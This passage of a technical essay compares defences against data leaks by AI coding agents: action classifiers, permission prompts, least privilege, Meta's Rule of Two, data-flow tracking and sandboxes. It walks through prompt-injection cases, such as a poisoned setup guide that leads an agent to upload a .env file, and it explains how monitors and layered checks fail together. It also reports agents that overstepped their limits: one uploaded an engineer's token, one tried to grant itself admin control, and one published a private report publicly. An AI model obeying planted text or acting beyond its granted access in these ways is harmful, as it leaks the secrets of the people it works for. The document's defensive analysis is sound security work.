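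Real developers may do better than the study's testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own passwords were at stake would presumably take more care. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Nor does it say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 89% describes auto mode's performance on those few.

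These weaknesses probably don't reverse the result for people who click through prompts, because auto mode would still catch many more dangerous commands than real developers even if they caught four times as many as the testers did. The study shows much less about people who read every command. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually.

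### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, with 10 for something like leaking a company's entire source code, 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 0 for overwriting a scratch file. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

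Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. The share for auto mode was 2.4%, and it was also lower than for manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study because nobody assigned the sessions to a mode at random. Auto mode was still optional in the spring, and the people who chose it may have had different projects or habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, as an invented example, that there were 10,000 sessions in each mode and the pipeline flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the others:

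manual approval: 10,000 × 1% × 6.3% ≈ 6 sessions with serious harm

auto mode: 10,000 × 3% × 2.4% ≈ 7 sessions with serious harm

Auto mode would then have had slightly more harmful sessions overall, despite its lower percentage. Readers can't rule this out because Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions. The grading model must also have made mistakes, but these would distort the comparison only if they affected the two groups differently, for instance if a blocked command in the transcript led to more lenient grading.

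Anthropic published both studies to support its decision to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The tester study is stronger because each dangerous command went to both a person and the classifier.

### Clearer prompts and standing rules

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed each action individually stopped 59.6% of the overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, which described the data, recipient or amount involved in plain language. They also had more reason to stay alert than a developer does, because more than a third of the actions were overreach. Some of their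 approvals were probably not mistakes. For instance, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

A second group set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. After statistical adjustment, this group stopped 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan recruited extra people for this group after random assignment ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

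An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the prompt appears, when the user may be busy. A company that wants to prevent a particular leak should therefore block the action, such as with a deny rule or a hard deny rule, instead of relying on a prompt.

### Least privilege

Willison accepted the main lesson of the tester study but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He concluded that agents should run without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This is a strict form of least privilege, an old security principle that each person or program should get only the access its task requires.

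An agent that uses the developer's own login can usually do everything the developer can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorised to take there. A narrower token could give access to only the repository the agent is working on and expire when the session ends. Anthropic records a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. The same mistake would have exposed much less with a narrow, short-lived token.

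Roles can limit an agent in the same way. In another incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier caught the mismatch. If the agent's own role had not allowed it to grant that control, the request would have failed even without a classifier.

A separate account for the agent makes its actions easier to trace and lets a company shut the account down without locking out the developer. Claude Cowork partly follows this approach by keeping the user's credentials in the computer's keychain and giving the virtual machine a limited session token. Anthropic says this token can be revoked independently of the user's credentials.

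In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of developers said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Read-only access works well against destructive mistakes, but it does not prevent leaks. An agent with read-only access to a customer database could still copy a row into a public bug report. Making the agent's access to outside services read-only is more useful for preventing leaks, because the agent then can't post there.

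GitHub takes this approach in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in automated jobs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says that everything in an ordinary automated job shares the same access, and a hijacked agent could reach login secrets and contact any server. In Agentic Workflows, the agent has read-only permissions by default. To open a pull request or post a comment, it writes a structured request, and a separate job with its own permissions carries out the requests that the team has permitted. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* says that this also lets the system validate requests and limit how many of each kind it carries out.

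The agent still writes the text of the comment, so the comment could leak private data. GitHub places redaction and detection steps between the agent and the job that posts the comment, but these can miss things too. Teams can also configure some outputs to publish without human review.

### Fewer prompts, and plans instead of commands

Even an agent with minimal access may need to take a few actions that could do lasting harm, mostly by sending something out or destroying it. Permission prompts are best used for these actions. In Claude Code, a developer can use auto mode for routine work and add an ask rule for pushes, so that every push command written in the usual way still needs a person's approval. Anthropic advises against replacing review of sensitive operations with auto mode.

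The vehicle technology company Nuro started building a similar system before auto mode existed. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, its prototype sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack.

Showing fewer prompts won't by itself make people attentive, since even the testers who had seen few prompts approved most of the dangerous commands. The prompt also has to explain the action. For a possible leak, it should name the data and the recipient, as Yan's prompts did. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can undo an action, and letting the user reject a whole approach as well as a single command. If a developer refuses an upload to one public site because the report is confidential, the agent should not then try another.

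A user can also review a plan instead of individual commands. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent researches the task and writes a proposal, and it normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. The user makes one decision, at a planned point, based on text that explains the purpose of the work. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read these proposals.

But a plan can't include instructions the agent hasn't read yet. If the agent first opens the poisoned setup guide while carrying out the plan, the plan the developer approved won't mention the upload. If it opens the guide while planning, the upload may appear in the plan as a routine validation step. The agent can also run shell commands to explore the project before the plan exists, so those commands still need the usual checks. Plan review is therefore more useful against overeagerness and misunderstandings than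 against injection.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A team can also design sessions so that the three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta never occur together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
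- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changes such as deleting a database, so the rule also covers attacks that destroy data. If a task needs all three properties and can't continue in a new session with an empty context, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

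Meta's example of a coding agent works on internal systems (property B) and can change them (property C), so the developers restrict what it reads. They filter its sources by author, and people review material the filter has wrongly excluded.

An agent may also change its properties during a session. It could start with internet access and no private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. That loss must be permanent, because anything planted during the first phase is still in the agent's context during the second.

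The rule addresses only attacks, so an agent with just properties B and C can still leak data by accident. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule's exception for supervised agents depends on the quality of the supervision, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. The tester study suggests that ordinary permission prompts are not reliable enough for this supervision.

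Separating sessions also works only if untrusted text doesn't pass between them. Agents increasingly keep memories, instruction files and working folders from one session to the next. Anthropic warns that an injection stored in any of these will load again each time the agent starts. The second session would then have property A even though it began with an empty context.

### Tracking where data came from

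Data-flow tracking applies a similar restriction to each action instead of to the whole session. Systems such as FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL track data through the agent's planning and its calls to well-defined tools, like one that sends email. *Flowsh* extends the method to shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text.

The shell gives every file and network source two labels. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. A command's label combines the labels of everything that could have influenced it:

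command's label = agent's label ⊔ labels of the files it opened ⊔ labels of the servers it contacted

The symbol ⊔ combines the labels of the inputs into one that is at least as strict as each of them. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read text derived from both.

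A monitor in the Linux kernel records each file that the command or its child programs open. When the command tries to contact a server, the proxy allows the request if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. Everything that influenced the command is trusted.
2. The server's owner may read the data.

The shell therefore blocks a request when untrusted text, private data and an unauthorised destination are all present, which is a version of the lethal trifecta that a program can check.

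In the .env example, suppose the setup guide is labelled untrusted and only the developer may read the .env file. Once the agent reads the guide, the agent is labelled untrusted too. A command that opens the .env file is also labelled private to the developer, so the proxy blocks the upload to the stranger's server, however the agent worded the command. The agent can then ask the developer to approve that destination for a single later command. The shell holds back all file changes until the command ends, then checks them and stores the labels with the files, so the record of where the data came from carries over to new sessions.

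The researchers tested the shell with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks, 89 tasks from the Terminal-Bench collection and 19 injection attacks. They made the worst-case assumption that the attacker controlled everything the model did as soon as it read an injection. The table shows the results when nobody was available to approve blocked actions.

| Protection | Successful attacks | Office and research tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
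|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox that allows everything | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox, based on Claude Code's | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

The shell stopped all attacks without relying on the model to resist them, but it lowered task success by 35 percentage points on the office and research tasks and by 16 on Terminal-Bench. With an approver available, completion rose to 88.2% and 67.8%, respectively. The approver received 1.2 requests per completed office or research task, compared with 6.7 when the lax sandbox sought approval for every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. But the approver was simulated and never made a mistake, whereas a real developer would sometimes approve an attack. The researchers haven't tested whether the extra information about data flows helps people decide.

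The labels also have to be right. If a team labels everything in a downloaded project as trusted, the planted line counts as trusted too, and the upload goes through. Under the tested policy, the shell would also allow an accidental leak in a session that had read only trusted data. Removing *Flowsh*'s exception for trusted data can block such leaks, but would interrupt more legitimate work.

### When a task needs all three conditions

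The main objection to both the Rule of Two and data-flow tracking is that useful coding work often has to combine the things they try to keep apart. To fix a bug that a stranger has reported, an agent may have to read the report, work on private code, download a package and push the result. In *Flowsh*, the agent without approvals completed all 24 runs of tasks that didn't combine untrusted and private data, but only 6 of the 27 runs of tasks that did. With the perfect approver, it completed 21 of those 27.

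Supporters of these designs reply that a team can often split the work. One agent without access to private code could read the bug report and fill in a short form with the software version, the type of error and the affected feature. A second agent without internet access could read the form and fix the code. A separate job could then push the fix to one fixed branch. No single step would have all three properties, and the attacker's text would have to pass through the form to reach the private code.

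The form has to be restrictive, because if the first agent writes a free-text summary, it may repeat the planted instructions. Anthropic notes that helper agents can isolate untrusted content by returning structured facts, but warns that this creates a new weakness if the main agent trusts a helper's output more than the original text. A restrictive form also loses information, since the detail that explains the bug may not fit any of the fields.

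Splitting is therefore most practical for routine work whose steps a team knows in advance, such as sorting bug reports or updating dependencies. It suits exploratory debugging less well, because the developer doesn't know beforehand which web page, log or private file will matter. For that work, a team may have to accept a session with all three properties, give the agent as few secrets as possible, and limit where it can send data.

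## Which guardrail stops which leak

A team should combine protections based on the leaks it expects, because each one relies on different information. An injection screen checks the text the agent reads, an action classifier checks the user's request and the proposed action, a deny-list blocks whatever matches a pattern, and a sandbox with egress control restricts where data can be sent. Least privilege limits what the agent can reach in the first place.

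The table rates the five protections against the same seven leaks. It assumes a careful setup, in which the classifier has hard deny rules, the sandbox permits only a few hosts, and the agent's credentials cover only its task. "Likely" means the protection would usually stop the leak, and "maybe" means the result depends on a model's judgment or a particular setting. The ratings are based on how each protection works, not on tests.

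| Leak | What makes it a leak | Injection screen | Action classifier | Deny-list | Sandbox | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted line makes the agent upload the .env file | The user didn't ask to send passwords out | Maybe | Likely | Maybe | Likely | Likely |
| The agent publishes a report on a public site after an internal upload fails | The report is private and the site is public | No | Likely | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
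| A pull-request description contains private details | Some details are private and outsiders can read them | No | Maybe | No | No | Maybe |
| A harmful dependency runs during a normal install | The package's code steals data | No | No | No | Likely | Maybe |
| A build-pipeline change would leak a secret later | The change will send the secret out when it runs | No | Maybe | Maybe | No | Maybe |
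| The agent sends data through an approved service | The receiving account belongs to someone else | Maybe | Maybe | No | No | Maybe |
| A deceived user asks for the leak | The data's owner hasn't approved the transfer | No | Maybe | Maybe | Likely | Likely |

A protection can sometimes stop a leak without the fact in the second column. For example, a sandbox can stop a harmful dependency without any information about its code if the code tries to contact an unlisted host. The pull request, the pipeline change and the approved service are the hardest cases because no single protection is likely to stop them.

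### The .env file and the misplaced report

Three guardrails could each stop the .env upload on their own. The classifier can block it because the command doesn't match the request, and the sandbox can block it because of the destination address. Least privilege works if the real passwords were never in the file. The deny-list and the injection screen rate only "maybe". A program can still open the file despite the deny-list, and the screen may miss the planted line because it sounds like a real setup step.

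The misplaced report is harder to stop because nobody planted anything for an injection screen to find. Anthropic's classifier blocked the upload, and the agent's earlier attempt to use an internal drive was a good clue that the report was internal. A deny rule would have worked only if someone had listed the public site in advance. A sandbox would have blocked the site unless it was on the list of permitted sites, but a team that keeps its own code on the same service would probably have permitted it. An agent without an account there couldn't have published the report, unless the site accepts anonymous posts.

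### Private details in a pull request

A pull request can go to the correct destination and still leak data in its text, such as a customer's name. The sandbox can't prevent this because it has to allow access to the code-hosting service. A deny rule can stop the agent from opening pull requests altogether, but only the classifier can check the text for details like this.

One of Anthropic's default soft rules covers this case by treating internal file paths, code names, infrastructure identifiers and data from live services as sensitive when the repository is public or outside the trust boundary. A company's own public repositories count as public. For live personal data, such as a customer's email address, the user must name both the details and the recipient, even if the repository is private.

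To apply the rule, the classifier needs information showing that a harmless-looking word is the code name of an unreleased product, or that an email address came from a customer database rather than the project's contact page. The agent may have got this information from a tool result, which Claude Code leaves out of its requests to the classifier. A company can supply some of the missing information by describing its sensitive data in the environment entries.

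It can also add an ask rule for the command that opens pull requests. A permission prompt is more useful here than in most cases, because the command usually contains the description, so the developer can read exactly what will become public. Least privilege can keep customer data away from the agent, but not details that the agent needs for the fix.

### Code that runs out of sight

The classifier could stop a harmful dependency only if it had information about what the package's code does. Anthropic's default exceptions allow the agent to install packages that the project already declares. The injection screen examines the installation's output, but the code has already run by then. A deny-list can block either packages already known to be harmful or all installations.

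The sandbox does better because it limits what the code can do while running. Anthropic lists malicious dependencies among the dangers that sandboxing reduces. But the package stays in the project, so if the developer later starts the program from an ordinary terminal, the same code runs with the developer's full access.

A company can make this case easier for the classifier by running an internal registry that holds only packages the company has checked. If the environment entries name that registry, the default rules block installations that bypass it for a public one. The classifier still can't evaluate the code, but it can usually identify where the package comes from.

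The pipeline change has the opposite problem, because its code may be in plain view but does nothing yet. The leak happens later, on a build server that the developer's sandbox doesn't cover. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks such changes when the agent commits or pushes them. According to Anthropic, the rule covers three kinds of change:

- a pipeline that passes a secret to a destination that doesn't already receive it;
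- a script that reads a store of secrets and sends the data out;
- a setting that widens what a deployment publishes.

The rule applies on every branch, whether or not the push starts the pipeline. The classifier has to predict what the configuration will do. It may lack information about which destinations already receive the secret, because the existing configuration is in a file the agent read.

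A deny rule against editing the pipeline's folder requires no prediction, but it blocks legitimate changes too. Another option is to give build jobs only the secrets they need, and only after a person has reviewed the change. The default rules help by blocking the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, but the merge block comes too late if the pipeline runs as soon as someone pushes a branch.

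### Approved services and deceived users

A sandbox that checks only host names lets an agent send data to the wrong account on an approved service, as happened with Claude Cowork. Narrowing the agent's own credentials wouldn't have prevented that leak, because the attacker supplied a different credential.

The classifier may notice an unfamiliar account or repository in a command, but an overly broad environment entry can remove this protection. A company should list its own organisation on a hosting service as trusted rather than the whole service, because otherwise the classifier may accept transfers to any account there. Permission rules can also widen access. According to Anthropic, a rule that lets the agent fetch pages from a domain also adds that domain to the sandbox's allowed list, so shell commands can send data there.

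A company may not discover such a leak afterwards. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result makes the agent send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore inspects tool results as they arrive, even though this adds delay.

A deceived user undermines the classifier differently, because the request itself can get past the soft rules. With a hard deny rule, the classifier only has to decide whether the data is secret and the destination is external. It may still get this wrong, because whoever wrote the deceptive request also chose how to describe the data and the destination. Limits on credentials and hosts don't depend on that description, but they help only if the deceived user can't change them. They therefore suit a company better than a developer who manages their own settings.

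### Why layers fail together

Since no protection covers every case, teams combine several. The benefit depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose, as an invented example, that a planted instruction deceives the agent in 10% of attempts, that 5% of the resulting uploads go to a host the sandbox permits, and that the classifier misses 7% of harmful uploads. If these failures are independent, the share of attempts that succeed is:

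10% × 5% × 7% = 0.035%

That is about one attempt in 2,900. But an instruction that looks enough like routine work to deceive the agent may also lead to a command that looks routine to the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the agent has a chance of getting past the classifier too, although the classifier never reads the injected text. Suppose that the classifier misses 60% of the attacks that have deceived the agent:

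10% × 5% × 60% = 0.3%

The difference matters most when an attacker keeps trying. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

failures independent: 1 − (1 − 0.00035)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 30%

agent and classifier fail together: 1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Both miss rates could describe the same classifier. Suppose a test gives it the harmful command from every attack, including the 90% of attacks that the agent would have ignored. If it misses 60% of the commands from attacks that deceive the agent and 1.1% of the others, its overall miss rate is still 7%:

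10% × 60% + 90% × 1.1% ≈ 7%

A team comparing products should therefore look for the miss rate on attacks that have already deceived the agent.

Anthropic's tester study measured overlapping failures between auto mode and human testers, rather than between auto mode and an agent. In the study, 110 dangerous commands got past both, compared with about 100 if the two had failed independently. The excess is small partly because the testers approved most of the commands.

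An agent and a classifier may share weaknesses, especially if they run on related models. Anthropic says that if the classifier's default model is unavailable, Claude Code uses the session's model instead, or an Opus model if the session runs on Fable. Recent versions also let users choose the classifier's model. A less closely related model might share fewer of the agent's errors, but it could also be a worse classifier.

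A sandbox adds a different kind of protection, because persuasive wording doesn't change a fixed list of hosts. But an attacker can still choose a host on the list. In the invented example, the sandbox would then stop nothing, and 10% × 60% = 6% of attempts would succeed. About 50 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

The result is also 6% when the classifier can open hosts for individual commands, if it misjudges the host every time it misjudges the command. A short, locked list of allowed hosts avoids both problems, as long as the attacker can't receive data through any of them.

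### What each protection costs

| Protection | Setup | Delay | Model charges | Wrongful blocks | Lost capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection screen | None in Claude Code | A scan of each tool result | Anthropic lists none | None if it only warns | Little |
| Action classifier | Describing trusted systems and sensitive data | A round trip for each check | Depends on the plan | 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March test | Little, because the agent can usually try another way |
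| Deny-list | Writing and testing rules | Negligible | None | Harmless actions that match | Whatever the rules forbid |
| Sandbox | Listing hosts and folders, then adding exceptions | Small, but a virtual machine has to start | None | Harmless connections to unlisted hosts | Tools that don't work inside |
| Least privilege | Creating narrow accounts and tokens | Waiting when a task needs more access | None | Legitimate work beyond the granted access | Often the most |

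Subscribers on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans no longer pay for the classifier. On Enterprise plans, API accounts and cloud platforms, the classifier requests that Claude Code sends count toward token usage, according to Anthropic's current documentation. When the server does the review, there are no separate requests to count.

Most of the delay comes from shell commands and network operations. If each check took a hypothetical one second, 200 checks would add just over three minutes to a job. Permission prompts can delay a job far longer, since the agent waits until somebody answers. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. These users may already have been more productive before they chose auto mode, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

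Wrongful blocks add up in a large company. If 500 developers' agents each took 100 harmless actions a day that needed review (again, invented numbers), a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce 200 wrongful blocks a day. Anthropic says each one typically leads to a single retry.

The sandbox takes more maintenance. On macOS, for example, GitHub's command-line tool may fail to verify secure connections inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's suggested fixes include running the tool outside the sandbox with its stored login. The sandbox then no longer limits a tool that can open pull requests, so the developer depends on the classifier and permission rules to keep private details out of them.

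A well-configured sandbox can also reduce the number of actions the classifier has to review. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox first, such as by adding a scratch folder or a precise rule for the test command, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve the same requests repeatedly. The rules have to stay narrow because any action they allow skips review.

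Model review is still worth using when nobody can write the rule in advance. For example, no list of patterns can specify every private detail that might appear in a pull-request description. Trębacz and colleagues describe Auto-review as a compromise that is less deterministic than traditional security systems but more expressive.

### A solo developer on trusted code

A developer who works alone on familiar code faces fewer planted instructions, so overeager actions, private details in public text and harmful dependencies matter more. Auto mode is a good starting point because it needs almost no setup and handles the first two better than a pattern can. The developer should also turn on the sandbox, the only protection in the table that is likely to stop a harmful dependency. On Windows, the sandbox requires running Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs.

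Claude Code has a setting that blocks file reads outside the working directories. Anthropic says it also hides the home folder from sandboxed commands, except for certain paths. This protects most login keys without a separate rule for each. The setting doesn't cover the .env file, which is inside the project, so that file should contain only test passwords where possible.

Letting the classifier approve hosts is reasonable here. The developer gives up some independence between the layers but avoids maintaining a long list. Attackers also have few chances to retry. If the project is public, an ask rule for opening pull requests adds a useful check. A long deny-list would add little, because the developer can remove the rules.

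### An unattended agent that reads public content

An agent that sorts bug reports for an open-source project overnight should depend as little as possible on a model's judgment to prevent leaks. Anyone can submit a report, so a thousand injection attempts are plausible, and nobody is present to answer a permission prompt.

The best protection is to give the agent nothing private. If the repository is public and the agent holds only a token for reading it, an attacker who succeeds with an injection can steal little apart from the login that Claude Code uses. A separate job can then post the results in a fixed format. The whole process should run in a container or virtual machine that can reach only a short, fixed list of hosts. Anthropic publishes an example container whose firewall blocks every destination the team hasn't approved.

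Scripted runs need an extra precaution because Claude Code never shows its trust dialog in them, so nobody gets a chance to reject a repository's settings. For repositories the user didn't write, Anthropic describes start-up options that make Claude Code ignore the project's settings files and hooks.

Sorting reports needs only a few commands, so the team can approve those in advance and refuse everything else without a classifier. If the agent also has to write and test fixes, the list of approved commands becomes hard to maintain, and auto mode inside the container is more practical. The injection screen is worth keeping in either case because it requires no work, but the design shouldn't depend on it. Anthropic also advises that after an unattended run, the team check the folders the agent could write to, because the agent may have left a change there that takes effect the next time someone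 starts Claude Code.

### A regulated company

A company that handles patient records has to protect them even from employees who make mistakes or are tricked. It should start by keeping the records off developers' computers and testing with made-up data. An agent can then still leak code, but it has no patient records to leak.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code sessions start in Manual mode by default in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but auto mode and bypassPermissions remain available. Manual mode alone would be a weak safeguard, given how many dangerous commands the testers approved. The company should turn off bypassPermissions and choose deliberately between Manual and auto mode.

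In any mode, the company should use managed settings to require the sandbox and lock the list of hosts, mainly to protect against a deceived employee. Deny rules can block particular outside tools. In auto mode, hard deny rules can cover prohibitions that need interpretation, such as a ban on putting patient details in any message to an outside party. The environment entries should describe the company's legal limits as well as its sensitive data. Anthropic suggests starting with the company's source-control organisation and main internal services, then adding the rest as blocks occur.

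According to Anthropic, when a company requires the sandbox, Claude Code ignores repository settings that would loosen it, but developers can still exclude commands from it in their personal settings or type commands themselves that run outside it. If a destination must stay unreachable, the company has to block it on its own network or run Claude Code in a virtual machine that developers can't reconfigure. It would also need device-management software to stop developers from running Claude Code elsewhere, because the shell sandbox is the only form of isolation that Claude Code enforces itself.
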